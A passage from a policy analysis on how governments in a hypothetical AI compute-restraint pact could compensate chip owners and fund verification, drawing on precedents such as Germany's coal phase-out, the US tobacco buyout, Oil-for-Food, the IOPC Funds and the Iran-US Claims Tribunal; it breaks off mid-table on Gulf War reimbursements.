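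Hill County, Texas, halted new data centres in its unincorporated areas for a year. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there is suing for $100 million over a cancelled investment, saying that the halt made those rights worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The law firm thinks the company's best argument may be that Texas counties have no power to impose such a halt, so the court might never rule on compensation. The length of a pause also matters. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but a pause of several decades would be much harder to call temporary.

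Musser suggests giving companies a way to claim compensation without challenging the whole law. The court threw out the Massachusetts law, which had no such procedure, but in the 1984 case the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent pesticide companies to arbitration over the value of their data. A government joining a restraint agreement could set up a claims panel, so that the limits stayed in force while companies disputed how much they were owed.

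Foreign owners may also be able to seek compensation under investment treaties. Many countries have signed treaties that let a foreign company take a government to arbitration if it expropriates an investment or treats it unfairly. K&L Gates, a law firm, says these treaties may protect data centre investors better than domestic law, but only if the investors arrange their ownership before a dispute is foreseeable. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, brought such a claim after Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, and Germany paid it about €1.4 billion in 2021 to settle. Members of the example pact could agree that limits on training do not count as expropriation under treaties between them. Their treaties with non-members would be unaffected, so a company might still route its investment through a country outside the pact.

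### What 100,000 chips are worth

Suppose a company in A bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, and has to retire them after one year. If it writes off the cost evenly over four years, the chips' book value has fallen by $750 million to $2.25 billion. Inspectors can check the purchase price against invoices, but the company chose the write-off period. With a six-year period, the book value would be $2.5 billion.

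Buyers might pay much less than that. If newer chips are better and year-old ones sell for $15,000 each, the company's chips are worth $1.5 billion. Once buyers expect the pact, the price might fall to $5,000, and the company's chips would be worth only $500 million. It would be unfair for A to pay this lower price, because A's own policy caused the fall. When the government takes property for a project, American courts normally ignore the project's effect on the property's value.

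The company would probably prefer to claim what the chips would have earned. At the rent of $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, and with customers using them 80% of the time, the chips would bring in $1.75 billion a year. If electricity, staff and the building cost $440 million, about $1.31 billion would be left.

| Basis of the claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resale value after news of the pact | $0.5 billion |
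| Resale value before news of the pact | $1.5 billion |
| Book value | $2.25 billion |
| Three years' earnings, if rents fall 30% each year | $2.5 billion |
| Three years' earnings, if rents stay the same | $3.9 billion |

The last two figures should be lower, because money that a company might earn in three years is worth less than money today. The company also shouldn't receive both book value and lost earnings, since it needed those earnings to recover the cost of the chips.

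If the company keeps its chips but can't rent them out for training, it should claim only the rent it loses. A fall in rent from $2.50 to $2.00 would cost it about $350 million a year, or $1.05 billion over three years. But if the pact also limits the supply of new chips, rents could rise, and the company might end up better off.

Models are harder to value than chips because they have no resale market. Records may show that a company spent $500 million training a model, but a better competing model could make it almost worthless within months. If a company has to stop using a finished model, compensation could cover the model's documented cost, depreciated over a year or two. The only evidence of an unbuilt model's value is the company's own forecast.

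### Germany's coal exit

Germany has used both auctions and negotiation to decide how much to pay companies for closing profitable assets early. Under a 2020 law, it will stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. The government held auctions for plants that burn hard coal and for small plants that burn lignite, a softer and dirtier coal. Each owner named the payment it would accept for every megawatt (MW) it closed.

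When owners offered more capacity than the government wanted to close, the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, ranked the bids by this formula:

price bid per MW ÷ average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per MW

Suppose the bid for one plant is €60,000 per MW, and the plant emits 6,000 tonnes per MW a year. The bid for another is €40,000 per MW, and that plant emits 2,000 tonnes per MW a year. The first bid works out to €10 per tonne of yearly emissions and the second to €20, so the bid for the dirtier plant wins even though it is higher. Winning bidders received the price they had bid, up to a legal maximum.

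In the first auction, the regulator wanted to close 4,000 MW and accepted bids for 4,788 MW, for about €317 million in total. The average was €66,259 per MW, well below the maximum of €165,000, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Competition pushed prices lower in the second auction, where no winner received more than €59,000 per MW. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* explains that owners bid low because compensation would end after 2027.

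An auction saves money only if some bidders expect to lose. Too few owners took part in the third auction, so every bid won, including one at the new maximum of €155,000. The average rose to about €102,800, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

The government could also close plants whose owners didn't bid. The final auction sought 542 MW but received bids for only about 280 MW, so the regulator ordered a plant of nearly 780 MW to stop burning coal, without compensation. Over seven rounds, 41 facilities with about 10,700 MW won payments, and the regulator ordered three others to stop, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

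For large lignite plants, the government negotiated instead. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned about 90% of lignite capacity, too much for real competition, and their plants depended on nearby mines whose plans also had to change. The government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. Green Planet Energy's *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023) calculates that this came to €253,000 per MW, 3.5 to 4 times the cost in the auctions. That gap was large enough to need explaining, even though Green Planet Energy, which supplies green electricity, had objected to the payments and its comparison leaves out differences such as the cost of restoring the mines earlier than planned.

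The European Commission, which has to approve such payments, doubted Germany's explanation. The Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) describes a model in which some plants would have run until 2061 without the new law. In today's money, Germany valued RWE's lost profits at €1.525 billion and the compensation, to be paid over 15 years, at €1.337 billion. Without the four plants due to close after 2030, the lost profits came to only €640 million. Germany had also counted 14 years of profit for an old plant without being able to confirm that the plant met pollution standards due to take effect within months.

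The Commission approved RWE's €2.6 billion in December 2023, after Germany had replaced its long forecasts with market prices covering no more than three years after each closure. Average electricity prices had risen from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, so nine plants were enough to justify the whole payment. Book value would have justified a much smaller payment. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) reports that 14 of RWE's 16 plants would have been fully written off by the time they closed, and the other two would have had about €570 million in book value left.

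RWE thus received more than four times the remaining book value of its plants. The payment was lawful, but the same sum looked excessive under one set of prices and reasonable under another. Lost profit therefore seems a poor basis for a fixed payment agreed years in advance. For LEAG, the Commission approved a better method in November 2025. Germany will first cover the extra costs of early closure, then use a formula to calculate lost profits when each plant closes. The total can't exceed €1.75 billion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

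A could buy chips through an auction, ranking bids by price per unit of computing capacity, and then order the remaining clusters to close without compensation. This would work best for small and medium-sized clusters, which have many owners. A few companies own most of the largest clusters, so A would probably have to negotiate with them, as Germany did with RWE and LEAG.

### The tobacco buyout

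German taxpayers compensated the coal companies, but when the United States ended its tobacco quotas in 2004, Congress made cigarette companies and other tobacco businesses pay the compensation. Since 1938 a federal programme had kept the price of tobacco leaf high by limiting how much farmers could sell. Each quota, or right to sell a certain amount, belonged to the owner of a farm, who often let someone else grow the crop.

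According to *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005), quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota that their farms had in 2002, and active growers received $3 a pound, both spread over ten yearly instalments. A landlord with a quota of 10,000 pounds received $70,000, and the tenant who grew the tobacco received $30,000, or less if the tenant had skipped a year between 2002 and 2004. About 416,000 owners and 57,000 growers were due $9.6 billion in total, with most growers counted in both groups because they also owned quota.

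Manufacturers and importers paid for this through a quarterly charge based on their share of the American market. It came to about $1 billion a year, or 5 cents per pack of cigarettes. The government set the total each year to match its costs, so farmers would still have been paid if smoking fell. The companies also benefited, because the law ended about $2.6 billion of payments they owed under an earlier agreement, and Womach reports that economists expected leaf prices to fall by 20–30%.

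The buyout did not pay anyone to stop growing tobacco. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) notes that farmers could afterwards grow it wherever they pleased. The buyout is therefore a better model for funding compensation than for restraining an industry. It also shows that a government may need to pay both the owner of an asset and the business that uses it. In AI, these might be a company that owns chips and a start-up that has rented them on a long contract.

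Suppose A has to retire a tenth of its 6 million chips and pays their owners $22,500 each, the book value in the earlier example. That costs $13.5 billion, nearly half the ten-year cost of the whole example pact. If A charged this to the owners of the 5.4 million chips still in use, they would pay $250 per chip per year for ten years, ten times the levy for verification. They would complain, but they would also face less competition, so it seems fair for them to pay at least part of the bill.

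### Why the purchase date matters

Congress passed the tobacco law in 2004 but based payments on each farm's 2002 quota, so later changes in quotas could not increase the total bill. The money went to whoever owned the farm when the president signed the law, so a late buyer could take over an existing claim but not create a new one. Compensation for chips would need a similar cut-off date.

Suppose A announces that it will pay book value for all retired chips, and the pact takes effect six months later. A company responds by buying another 100,000 chips for $3 billion. After six months, the chips have a book value of $2.625 billion, and the company has earned about $660 million from them after running costs. It ends up with about $3.28 billion, a profit of $280 million at almost no risk, and A has to pay for 100,000 chips that the company might not otherwise have bought. Like the credits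 for destroying HFC-23, the payment would encourage companies to produce more of what the agreement is meant to reduce.

A could prevent this by compensating only for chips bought before the negotiations became public, using manufacturers' sales records to check purchase dates. For orders that were already binding by then, it could cover the cancellation fee. If it announced a future cut-off date, companies would rush to buy before it. Setting the date too far in the past would give many owners good reason to fight the pact in court. For example, if the number of chips doubled every year, a cut-off two years before the pact would exclude three-quarters of them. The owners might still lose, since a company that buys chips while governments are openly discussing limits can hardly claim that it didn't expect them.

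### Whether developers deserve it

The moral case against compensation is that developers created the danger. If a factory poisons a river, the public does not normally pay it to stop. Opponents of Germany's payments to lignite companies made a similar argument, because the companies were to spend the money on restoring land they had mined. Some AI developers have publicly warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, so they can't claim ignorance. Payment could also encourage other companies to start something dangerous in the hope that a government will buy them out.

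Sanders argues more broadly that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and largely took it without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy replies that nearly every product relies on earlier knowledge and that authors whose work a company misused should sue for damages. But even if Sanders is right, his argument applies better to the profits from models than to chips that a company bought at full price.

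Companies are more likely to cooperate if they are paid. Germany told the European Commission that legal certainty was valuable in itself, and its contract with RWE included a clause against litigation. Cooperation would matter even more for AI, because a company can hide chips much more easily than a power station. At half speed, 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. Paying $2.25 billion to find and retire them may be worthwhile even if their owner doesn't deserve the money. Many owners also had no part in creating the danger. For example, a cloud company may have bought its chips to rent to hospitals and universities.

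A government could reasonably treat the four losses differently. It could pay book value for chips that it takes or permanently shuts down, cover unavoidable spending on cancelled projects, and pay for restricted chips only when their owners show a large loss. It should probably not pay for the expected profits of future models, because those claims are the hardest to check and the most closely tied to the danger. It would pay companies only after inspectors had counted their chips, and any company that hid some would lose its claim to compensation for the others.

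## Keeping administrative costs apart from settlement payments

Compensation could cost far more than inspection. In the example pact, the thirty smaller members receive $2 billion of compute a year, four times the verification body's budget. If A retired a tenth of its chips and paid book value for them, it would owe $13.5 billion, or 27 years of that budget. Paying for both from one account would therefore be risky. Suppose the pact has a single account that receives $2.5 billion a year, and B withholds $500 million because it thinks it is paying too much for compute. If the account's manager pays for the compute first, nothing is left for the inspectors.

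Administrators who are short of cash can also spend money their organisation owes to others. In the 1990s the UN covered gaps in its regular budget by borrowing from its peacekeeping accounts, and countries that had supplied troops waited years for reimbursement.

A dispute over compensation can end verification, as when North Korea expelled its inspectors within weeks of KEDO stopping its oil shipments. Separate accounts can keep inspectors paid during a dispute, but they couldn't have prevented the expulsion, because North Korea controlled access to its reactors.

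Several claims-settlement bodies have kept administrative costs separate from settlement payments, some much more fully than others. Most employed lawyers and claims assessors rather than inspectors, but they too had to protect a small, steady budget from large and unpredictable claims.

### Expenses taken out of awards

In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed how to settle their disputes from the American Civil War. Among other bodies, they created a mixed commission with one commissioner from each country and a third from Italy. It heard claims by British subjects against the United States and by American citizens against Britain, including claims for lost cotton.

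Article XVI of the treaty, which The Gazette reproduces, made each government pay its own commissioner and lawyers. The two governments shared all other expenses equally, but they could recover these by deducting up to 5% from every award. If the shared expenses were $100,000, the result would depend on how much the commission awarded:

| Total awards | Deducted from claimants | Left for each government |
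|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $100,000 | Nothing |

The commission made its final award on 25 September 1873, according to the Office of the Historian's *Appendix*. It rejected all 19 American claims and upheld 181 of the 478 British ones, for about $1.93 million. The governments could therefore deduct at most $96,500, all of it from British claimants, who would have covered both governments' halves of the expenses. A claimant awarded $10,000 could lose $500.

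A body funded by a share of its awards has a reason to make more of them. The treaty limited this danger by capping the deduction and leaving the governments to pay the rest. A later agreement between the same two countries kept the 5% rate but let them agree on a lower one. In a separate case, Britain paid $15.5 million over the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships built in British ports. By contrast, Congress did not charge the expenses of that arbitration to the fund for claimants, as the US Supreme Court later noted.

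The commission never held the money for its awards. The losing government had a year to pay, and claimants had no security if it refused. This worked because both governments were solvent and wanted the dispute to end, but rivals making a pact should not count on either condition.

### Fixed shares of Iraq's oil revenue

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, the UN Security Council required it to pay for the damage and to disarm under inspection. Oil sales were supposed to fund both, but for five years Iraq refused to sell oil on the Council's terms. During that time, donations and frozen Iraqi assets funded most of the inspectors' work, and the UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims for war damage, could pay hardly anyone.

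Iraq eventually accepted the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in December 1996. Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN escrow account that the Iraqi government could not draw on, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007) explains. The UN then divided the money by fixed percentages. Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, gives the shares for March 2000, and the UN Office of the Iraq Programme gives those that the Security Council adopted that December. The last column shows what became of a barrel sold for $25 under the later shares:

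| Use | March 2000 | From December 2000 | From a $25 barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian goods for central and southern Iraq | 54% | 59% | $14.75 |
| Humanitarian goods for northern Iraq | 13% | 13% | $3.25 |
| Compensation | 30% | 25% | $6.25 |
| UN administration | 2.2% | 2.2% | $0.55 |
| Weapons inspection | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.20 |

The inspectors received their 20 cents however many claims there were, which protected them well because claimants asked the Compensation Commission for more than $350 billion. But their income depended on the price of oil rather than on their workload. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme (2003) put total oil exports at $65 billion, and 0.8% of that is $520 million. The inspectors kept receiving their share from December 1998 to November 2002, when there were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. Such savings helped the inspection body survive after the programme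 ended in November 2003. The Security Council did not close the body until 2007 (United Nations, 2008).

The UN controlled the release of money, but Iraq kept some influence over how it was spent. Iraq chose its oil buyers and its suppliers of goods, while the UN approved the contracts and a Security Council committee approved the oil prices, according to ReliefWeb. This left room for fraud inside the humanitarian account. Separate accounts had kept the humanitarian money out of other budgets, but the UN could not tell from them whether a contract was honest. For example, a supplier could charge $11 million for goods worth $10 million and secretly return the extra $1 million to Iraqi officials. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that Iraq's government had collected about $1.8 billion through such kickbacks and illegal surcharges on oil.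 GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program Indicate the Need to Strengthen* (2006) called for stronger internal controls and oversight at the UN.

All these payments also depended on the same oil revenue. When Iraq stopped exporting for a month in April 2002 to protest against Israel's actions in the Palestinian territories, every account lost its income at the same time. Money already in one account could not easily cover a shortfall in another, because each account had its own purpose. That December, the escrow held $3.3 billion of oil revenue that Iraq had not allocated to any purchase, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard.

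Claimants also faced the risk that the Security Council would change their share. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Council cut it from 25% of Iraq's oil revenue to 5% so that the country could keep more money for reconstruction. On oil sales of $20 billion a year, this reduced the income for compensation from $5 billion to $1 billion. Payments stopped between 2014 and 2018, while Iraq fought Islamic State. The Compensation Commission had put individuals ahead of companies and governments, so most of the neediest claimants had been paid by then. It made its last payment in January 2022, after distributing $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants.

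The separation was also incomplete, because the Compensation Commission took its own running costs out of the compensation share. The 2.2% for administration covered the running of Oil-for-Food, not the assessment of war claims. Claimants therefore paid for the assessment of their own claims. The 1871 treaty also allowed this, but with a 5% limit.

### A general fund and a fund for each spill

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds pay people harmed by spills from oil tankers. The shipowner or its insurer pays first, up to a limit based on the size of the ship. The main fund, the 1992 Fund, covers losses above that limit. For spills since November 2003, the shipowner or insurer and the 1992 Fund together pay at most about £211 million per spill, according to the IOPC Funds' *Financial Review* (2026).

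Oil companies provide the money. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country has to contribute. Governments report the tonnages, and the 1992 Fund bills the companies directly. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Fund invoiced 261 contributors for more than £62 million in 2025.

The 1992 Fund divides this income according to the IOPC Funds' *Financial Regulations of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund 1992* (2019). A General Fund pays for administration and for the first 4 million Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account), or about £4.2 million, of each spill's costs. If a spill costs more than that, the members create a Major Claims Fund for it and collect a separate levy that they can use only for that spill. Once they have settled all its claims, they return any substantial surplus to the contributors.

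Take a refinery that receives 10 million tonnes of oil a year. For March 2026, the members set levies of £8 million for the General Fund and £26.5 million for three Major Claims Funds. Divided by the 1.43 billion tonnes that contributors received in 2024, these come to 2.4 pence per tonne. The refinery would owe about £242,000, of which £56,000 would go to the General Fund and £186,000 to victims of the three spills and the cost of handling their claims. (Its real bill would be slightly different, because each Major Claims Fund uses tonnages from the year before its spill.)

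This arrangement protects administrators from one large spill but not from many small ones. A single £30 million spill would take £4.2 million from the General Fund, whereas ten £3 million spills would take the full £30 million. In 2024 the General Fund spent £5.9 million on spills, more than the £5.3 million that the 1992 Fund spent on administration. Two new spills helped to reduce the General Fund's balance to £13.5 million, below the £15 million that members had set as its working capital.

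Two of the Major Claims Funds were also in deficit at the end of 2024, by £5.8 million and £5.4 million, while two others held £27.1 million and £19.5 million. The rules allow a fund with spare cash to lend to another, with interest. New levies in 2025 brought the two funds out of deficit. The members have set the General Fund's working capital for 2026 at £19 million.

Such loans are fairly safe because contributors nearly always pay. By November 2025 the 1992 Fund had collected 99.58% of all contributions it had ever levied. The IOPC Funds' *Internal Regulations 1992 Fund* (2025) sets interest on companies' late payments at two percentage points above a British bank base rate. The IOPC Funds (2018) have stricter rules for a smaller Supplementary Fund, which offers extra cover for very large spills. The Supplementary Fund pays claims from a separate Claims Fund, so no part of a claim falls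 on its administrative budget. These rules are untested because no spill has ever needed the Supplementary Fund.

The 1992 Fund also defers compensation to a country's public authorities if the country is two years behind with its oil reports or one of its companies is two years behind with its payments, though it still assesses their claims. At the end of 2025 this rule applied to 16 countries, including Russia, where two tankers had spilled oil a year earlier. The rule does not affect private victims, such as fishing families.

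The 1992 Fund can handle many small claims quickly. After the *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in February 2023, the Fund and the ship's insurer received 40,842 claims, mainly from people in the fishing industry. By the end of 2025 they had paid 36,873. The Fund can also pay when there is no insurer. In 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* spilled oil off Tobago. It was uninsured and nobody could establish who owned it, but the Fund paid £4.9 million in compensation the following year, mostly from the General Fund. If more ships sail without insurance, the 1992 Fund will have to cover losses that insurers now pay. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025) reports that several countries raised this as a financial risk to the Funds.

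Large cases are slower and more expensive. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, and its claims were still open at the end of 2025. By then the 1992 Fund had paid £106.6 million in compensation and £24.9 million, or 23 pence per pound of compensation, to lawyers, technical experts and others who handled the case. The Fund charges most such fees to a Major Claims Fund for the spill, so one difficult case does not use up the budget for permanent staff. Damage from the *Prestige* far exceeded the limit on compensation, so the 1992 Fund at first paid only 15% of each claim it had assessed.

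### Separate payers for the court and its awards

In January 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages, and the United States began to return frozen Iranian assets. Under the deal, known as the Algiers Declarations, the two countries created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. It heard claims by Americans who had lost property or contracts during Iran's revolution, along with some claims against the United States.

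The two governments share the expenses of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal equally, whoever wins. Awards to American claimants came from a separate Security Account, which the tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of frozen Iranian money to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into the account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever awards reduced the account below $500 million, Iran had to bring it back up to that level. This duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

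The money was in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, as escrow agent, and neither government held it, according to the Tractatenblad (1981), the Dutch treaty series. An American company that won its case could therefore collect its award without finding Iranian assets or persuading Iran to pay. In 1985 Congress authorised the US government to deduct a fee of 1.5% from the first $5 million of each award and 1% from the rest, to recover American costs. Sperry, a technology company, lost about $42,000 of its $2.8 million award to the fee. It argued that the government had taken its property, but in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the charge as a reasonable fee.

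Iran topped up the account for many years, sometimes with interest the account had earned. The two governments had disagreed over who should get this interest, and in 1982 the tribunal let Iran use it to top up the account. On 5 November 1992, large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped replenishing it.

Iran argued that it did not need to add more because only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest, and the account already held about four times as much as they could cost. It also complained that the United States had never had to provide a similar guarantee for awards in Iran's favour. The United States replied that the fixed minimum existed so that nobody had to guess the value of undecided claims. It added that its own counterclaim against Iran brought the total above $500 million.

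In December 2000, more than seven years after the United States brought the case, the tribunal ruled that Iran was violating its obligation. But it did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) records that Iran still did not replenish the account. The United States brought a second case and asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran did so. Iran answered that it had paid every award to American nationals and would add money if the tribunal ever needed it.

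American claimants therefore lost nothing from the breach. They had received roughly $2.5 billion in total, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*. The judges could rule against Iran without endangering their own budget because their salaries did not come from the Security Account. The rule itself was weak because a fixed minimum that made sense with thousands of pending claims became hard to justify when only a few were left, and because Iran faced no automatic penalty for ignoring it.

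### Which features protect inspectors and claimants

The main differences among the four arrangements are in who pays and who releases the money:

| Arrangement | Who pays for administration | Who pays claimants | Who releases payment to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 commission | Both governments, with up to 5% recoverable from awards | The losing government | The losing government |
| Iraq | Iraq, from 2.2% of oil revenue, with 0.8% for inspection | Iraq, from 25–30% of oil revenue until 2003 | UN Compensation Commission |
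| 1992 Fund | Oil companies, through the General Fund | Insurers first, then oil companies | 1992 Fund |
| Iran-US tribunal | Both governments equally | Iran, through the Security Account | Escrow agent, after an award |

A body's independence seems to depend as much on the number of payers as on the number of accounts. The Iran-US tribunal kept its budget apart from its awards, but either government could have withheld half of that budget. The 1992 Fund has many more payers, so its General Fund would lose only about 17% of its levy even if every company in India, the largest source of contributions, refused to pay. Iraq was the only payer under Oil-for-Food, but the buyers' money went to the UN first, so Iraq could cut off the inspectors' funding only by giving up its own oil income too.

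The Security Account paid claimants most reliably, because Iran's money was already there when they won. But the United States could demand this deposit only because it held billions of dollars in frozen assets. A and B would have to set money aside voluntarily. The 1992 Fund does not need such a large deposit because it can collect a new levy after each spill. This approach is cheaper but depends on contributors continuing to pay.

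None of these arrangements was both fast and generous in large cases. The 1871 commission finished in about two years but had fewer than 500 claims. The Compensation Commission took three decades to handle millions of claims, and the *Prestige* claimants had to accept partial payments while their case continued. When money is limited, paying small claims first is probably fairest, since delay harms a fishing family more than a government.

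### Accounts for the example pact

The example pact could borrow the separate payers of the Iran-US tribunal and the working capital of the 1992 Fund. It should avoid giving inspectors a fixed percentage of the settlement money, because their workload would not fall if the members agreed to provide less compute. With costs divided by declared compute, the accounts would be:

| Account | A pays | B pays | The thirty pay | Total |
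|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration, each year | $300 million | $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Administrative reserve, once | $180 million | $60 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| Settlement, each year | $1.5 billion | $500 million | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Settlement deposit, once | $750 million | $250 million | Nothing | $1 billion |

The administrative reserve would be large enough to replace A's dues for a year or B's for three years. If the verification body used any of it, the members would refill it with their next annual payments. The settlement deposit would cover six months of compute access. A bank in a country outside the pact could hold it and pay the interest to A and B in proportion to what each had deposited. When the pact ended, A and B would get back whatever remained of the deposit.

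Four rules would keep the accounts separate:

1. Neither account may lend to the other or pay the other's bills.
2. If a member pays only part of what it owes, the money goes to administration first.
3. The deposit from A can cover only what A owes, and the deposit from B only what B owes.
4. An outside auditor publishes the balance of each account every three months.

The 1992 Fund's internal loans have helped it to pay victims sooner, which is an argument against the first rule. But the Fund can expect its contributors to repay those loans through the next levy. If the pact's inspectors lent $500 million to the settlement account because B had not paid, they might never get it back. A ban could also leave the inspectors short of cash while $1 billion sat in the deposit. They could then borrow from a bank against members' unpaid dues, as the 1992 Fund's rules permit. The bank would charge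 interest, but that would be worth paying to keep the inspectors out of arguments about compensation.

### If B withholds its settlement share

Suppose B keeps paying for inspectors but refuses to pay its $500 million for compute. For the first six months, its $250 million deposit covers the gap, so the thirty receive everything they were promised. After that, the pact has $2 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion. How the loss falls depends on the accounts:

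| Arrangement | Inspectors, per year | Compute for the thirty, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One account, with equal cuts | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| One account, with compute paid first | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Separate accounts, after the deposit runs out | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

Separate accounts protect the inspectors' funding, but the thirty receive $100 million a year less than they would with equal cuts. An average member's access would fall from $67 million to $50 million. Some of the thirty might then ask why they should keep accepting inspectors. The pact could let them postpone their next step, such as removing more of the fast links between their chips, until B had paid. It should not let them expel inspectors, because a dispute over $500 million would then become a failure of verification.

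Separation may also encourage B to default. With a single account, B would know that refusing to pay could weaken inspections in A, which it presumably values. But it would also weaken inspections in B, which a government planning to cheat would welcome. It seems better to punish B without weakening inspections. For example, B could lose its vote on how the members divide the compute and owe interest on its debt. At 6%, a debt of $500 million would cost it $30 million a year. This probably wouldn't change the mind of a government determined not to pay, so A might have to decide whether keeping the thirty in the pact was worth another $500 million a year.

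If B also stopped paying for inspectors, the reserve would cover B's $100 million a year for three years. If A stopped paying both bills, the reserve would last only one year and the deposit would cover A's compute for six months. Separate accounts would give the members time, but no system of accounts could preserve the pact if A had decided to leave.

### If A disputes a claim

Suppose one of the thirty countries is due $67 million of compute in a year, about $50 million of it from A. The country claims that it received only $30 million from A because A's service kept failing, and it asks for the missing $20 million. A replies that the service worked and that the country failed to use it.

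A panel of outside experts could examine the usage records and decide within six months. Meanwhile, A would have to keep supplying the undisputed compute to this country and the other 29. If the panel ruled against A and A refused to pay, the bank would release $20 million from A's deposit, leaving $730 million.

A would have to refill its deposit, and might argue, as Iran did, that the remaining money was enough. The members could make this argument harder by setting the required deposit at the amount needed to cover A's next six months of compute access plus any award A had not yet paid. If the members agreed to halve the compute, A's required deposit would fall from $750 million to $375 million, and A could withdraw the difference. A missed refill could automatically reduce A's vote on settlement matters, so the other members wouldn't have to wait seven years for a ruling.

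The panel's income should not depend on its decisions. If the panel kept 5% of its awards, it would earn $1 million by ruling against A and nothing by ruling for A. The administration account could instead pay the panel a fixed $10 million a year, or 2% of the body's budget. Since A provides 60% of the money in that account, the members should set the panel's pay and terms in advance so that A cannot reduce them during a case.

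For very large claims, the pact should instead charge expert fees to the losing side. If all thirty countries claimed that a year of A's compute had been worthless, they would ask for $1.5 billion. Expert fees at 23% of the compensation, as in the *Prestige* case, would come to about $350 million, or 70% of the administration account. If the thirty won in full but A refused to pay, its $750 million deposit would cover only half of their awards. The panel could then pay each country half of what it was owed and record the rest as A's debt, while the inspectors continued to draw their salaries from the administration account.

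## Paying for enforcement

The example pact has accounts for its inspectors and for the compute it owes smaller members, but none for responding to a violation. The members can't predict how much a response would cost, but they can agree on how to divide the cost, and they can require each country to deposit money that it loses if it cheats.

### Detection, sanctions and force

The verification body can pay for monitoring declared data centres from its routine budget. Finding a hidden one may take satellites, intercepted messages and informants, which only a few governments have in any number. The United States spent more than $100 billion on intelligence in 2024, and 1% of that would be twice the cost of the pact's verification body. Other members could offer to share the expense, but an itemised bill would reveal the intelligence agency's methods.

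Whoever trades with the violator loses money when sanctions or export controls are imposed. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Enforcing an AI agreement this way would also cost Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands sales, because their companies are part of the chip supply chain. Countries that sell nothing to the violator would be just as safe if the sanctions worked, without losing any sales.

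The burden of using force falls on the fewest countries, since few could disable a defended data centre abroad. Those that did would also risk retaliation, which allies can't make up for with money.

When states can benefit from enforcement without paying for it, there may be too little of it. Suppose sanctions would cost state A $4 billion, and stopping the violation is worth $3 billion to A, $2 billion to state B and $3 billion to the thirty smaller members together. The total benefit is $8 billion, but A loses $1 billion if it acts alone. To gain from imposing the sanctions, A would need more than $1 billion from the others, each of which would prefer someone else to pay.

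The MIRI proposal leaves much of this work to the agreement's leading members. Scher and colleagues propose that members' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies search for existing chips. Members would also enforce the agreement themselves, with measures from sanctions up to seizing or disabling hardware, according to a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team.

The team acknowledges that monitoring even harmless countries outside the agreement would be costly. Small countries might hesitate to join because they have little intelligence capacity and the expense would be large relative to their economies. The team therefore expects founding members, including the United States and China, to do much of the monitoring in the early years, when most countries are still outside the agreement. Richer members would also help pay poorer members' costs.

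This is probably the only way to start, but besides paying a large bill, the founders would hold most of the evidence about suspected violations, and other members would have trouble checking it.

The post also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for countries outside the agreement to hire. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Paying 2,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, twice the verification body's budget. From the 1990s, the United States, the European Union and Japan did something similar at lower salaries, funding a centre in Moscow that gave research grants to former Soviet weapons scientists.

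### How allies paid for the Gulf War

The largest modern example of reimbursement followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The United States sent most of the forces that drove Iraq out and asked its allies for money. They pledged about $9.7 billion in 1990 and another $44.8 billion after a second appeal in early 1991. GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, shows that they had delivered nearly all of it by April 1992:

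| Payer | Cash | Goods and services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $12.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Kuwait | $16.0 billion | Under $0.1 billion | $16.1 billion |
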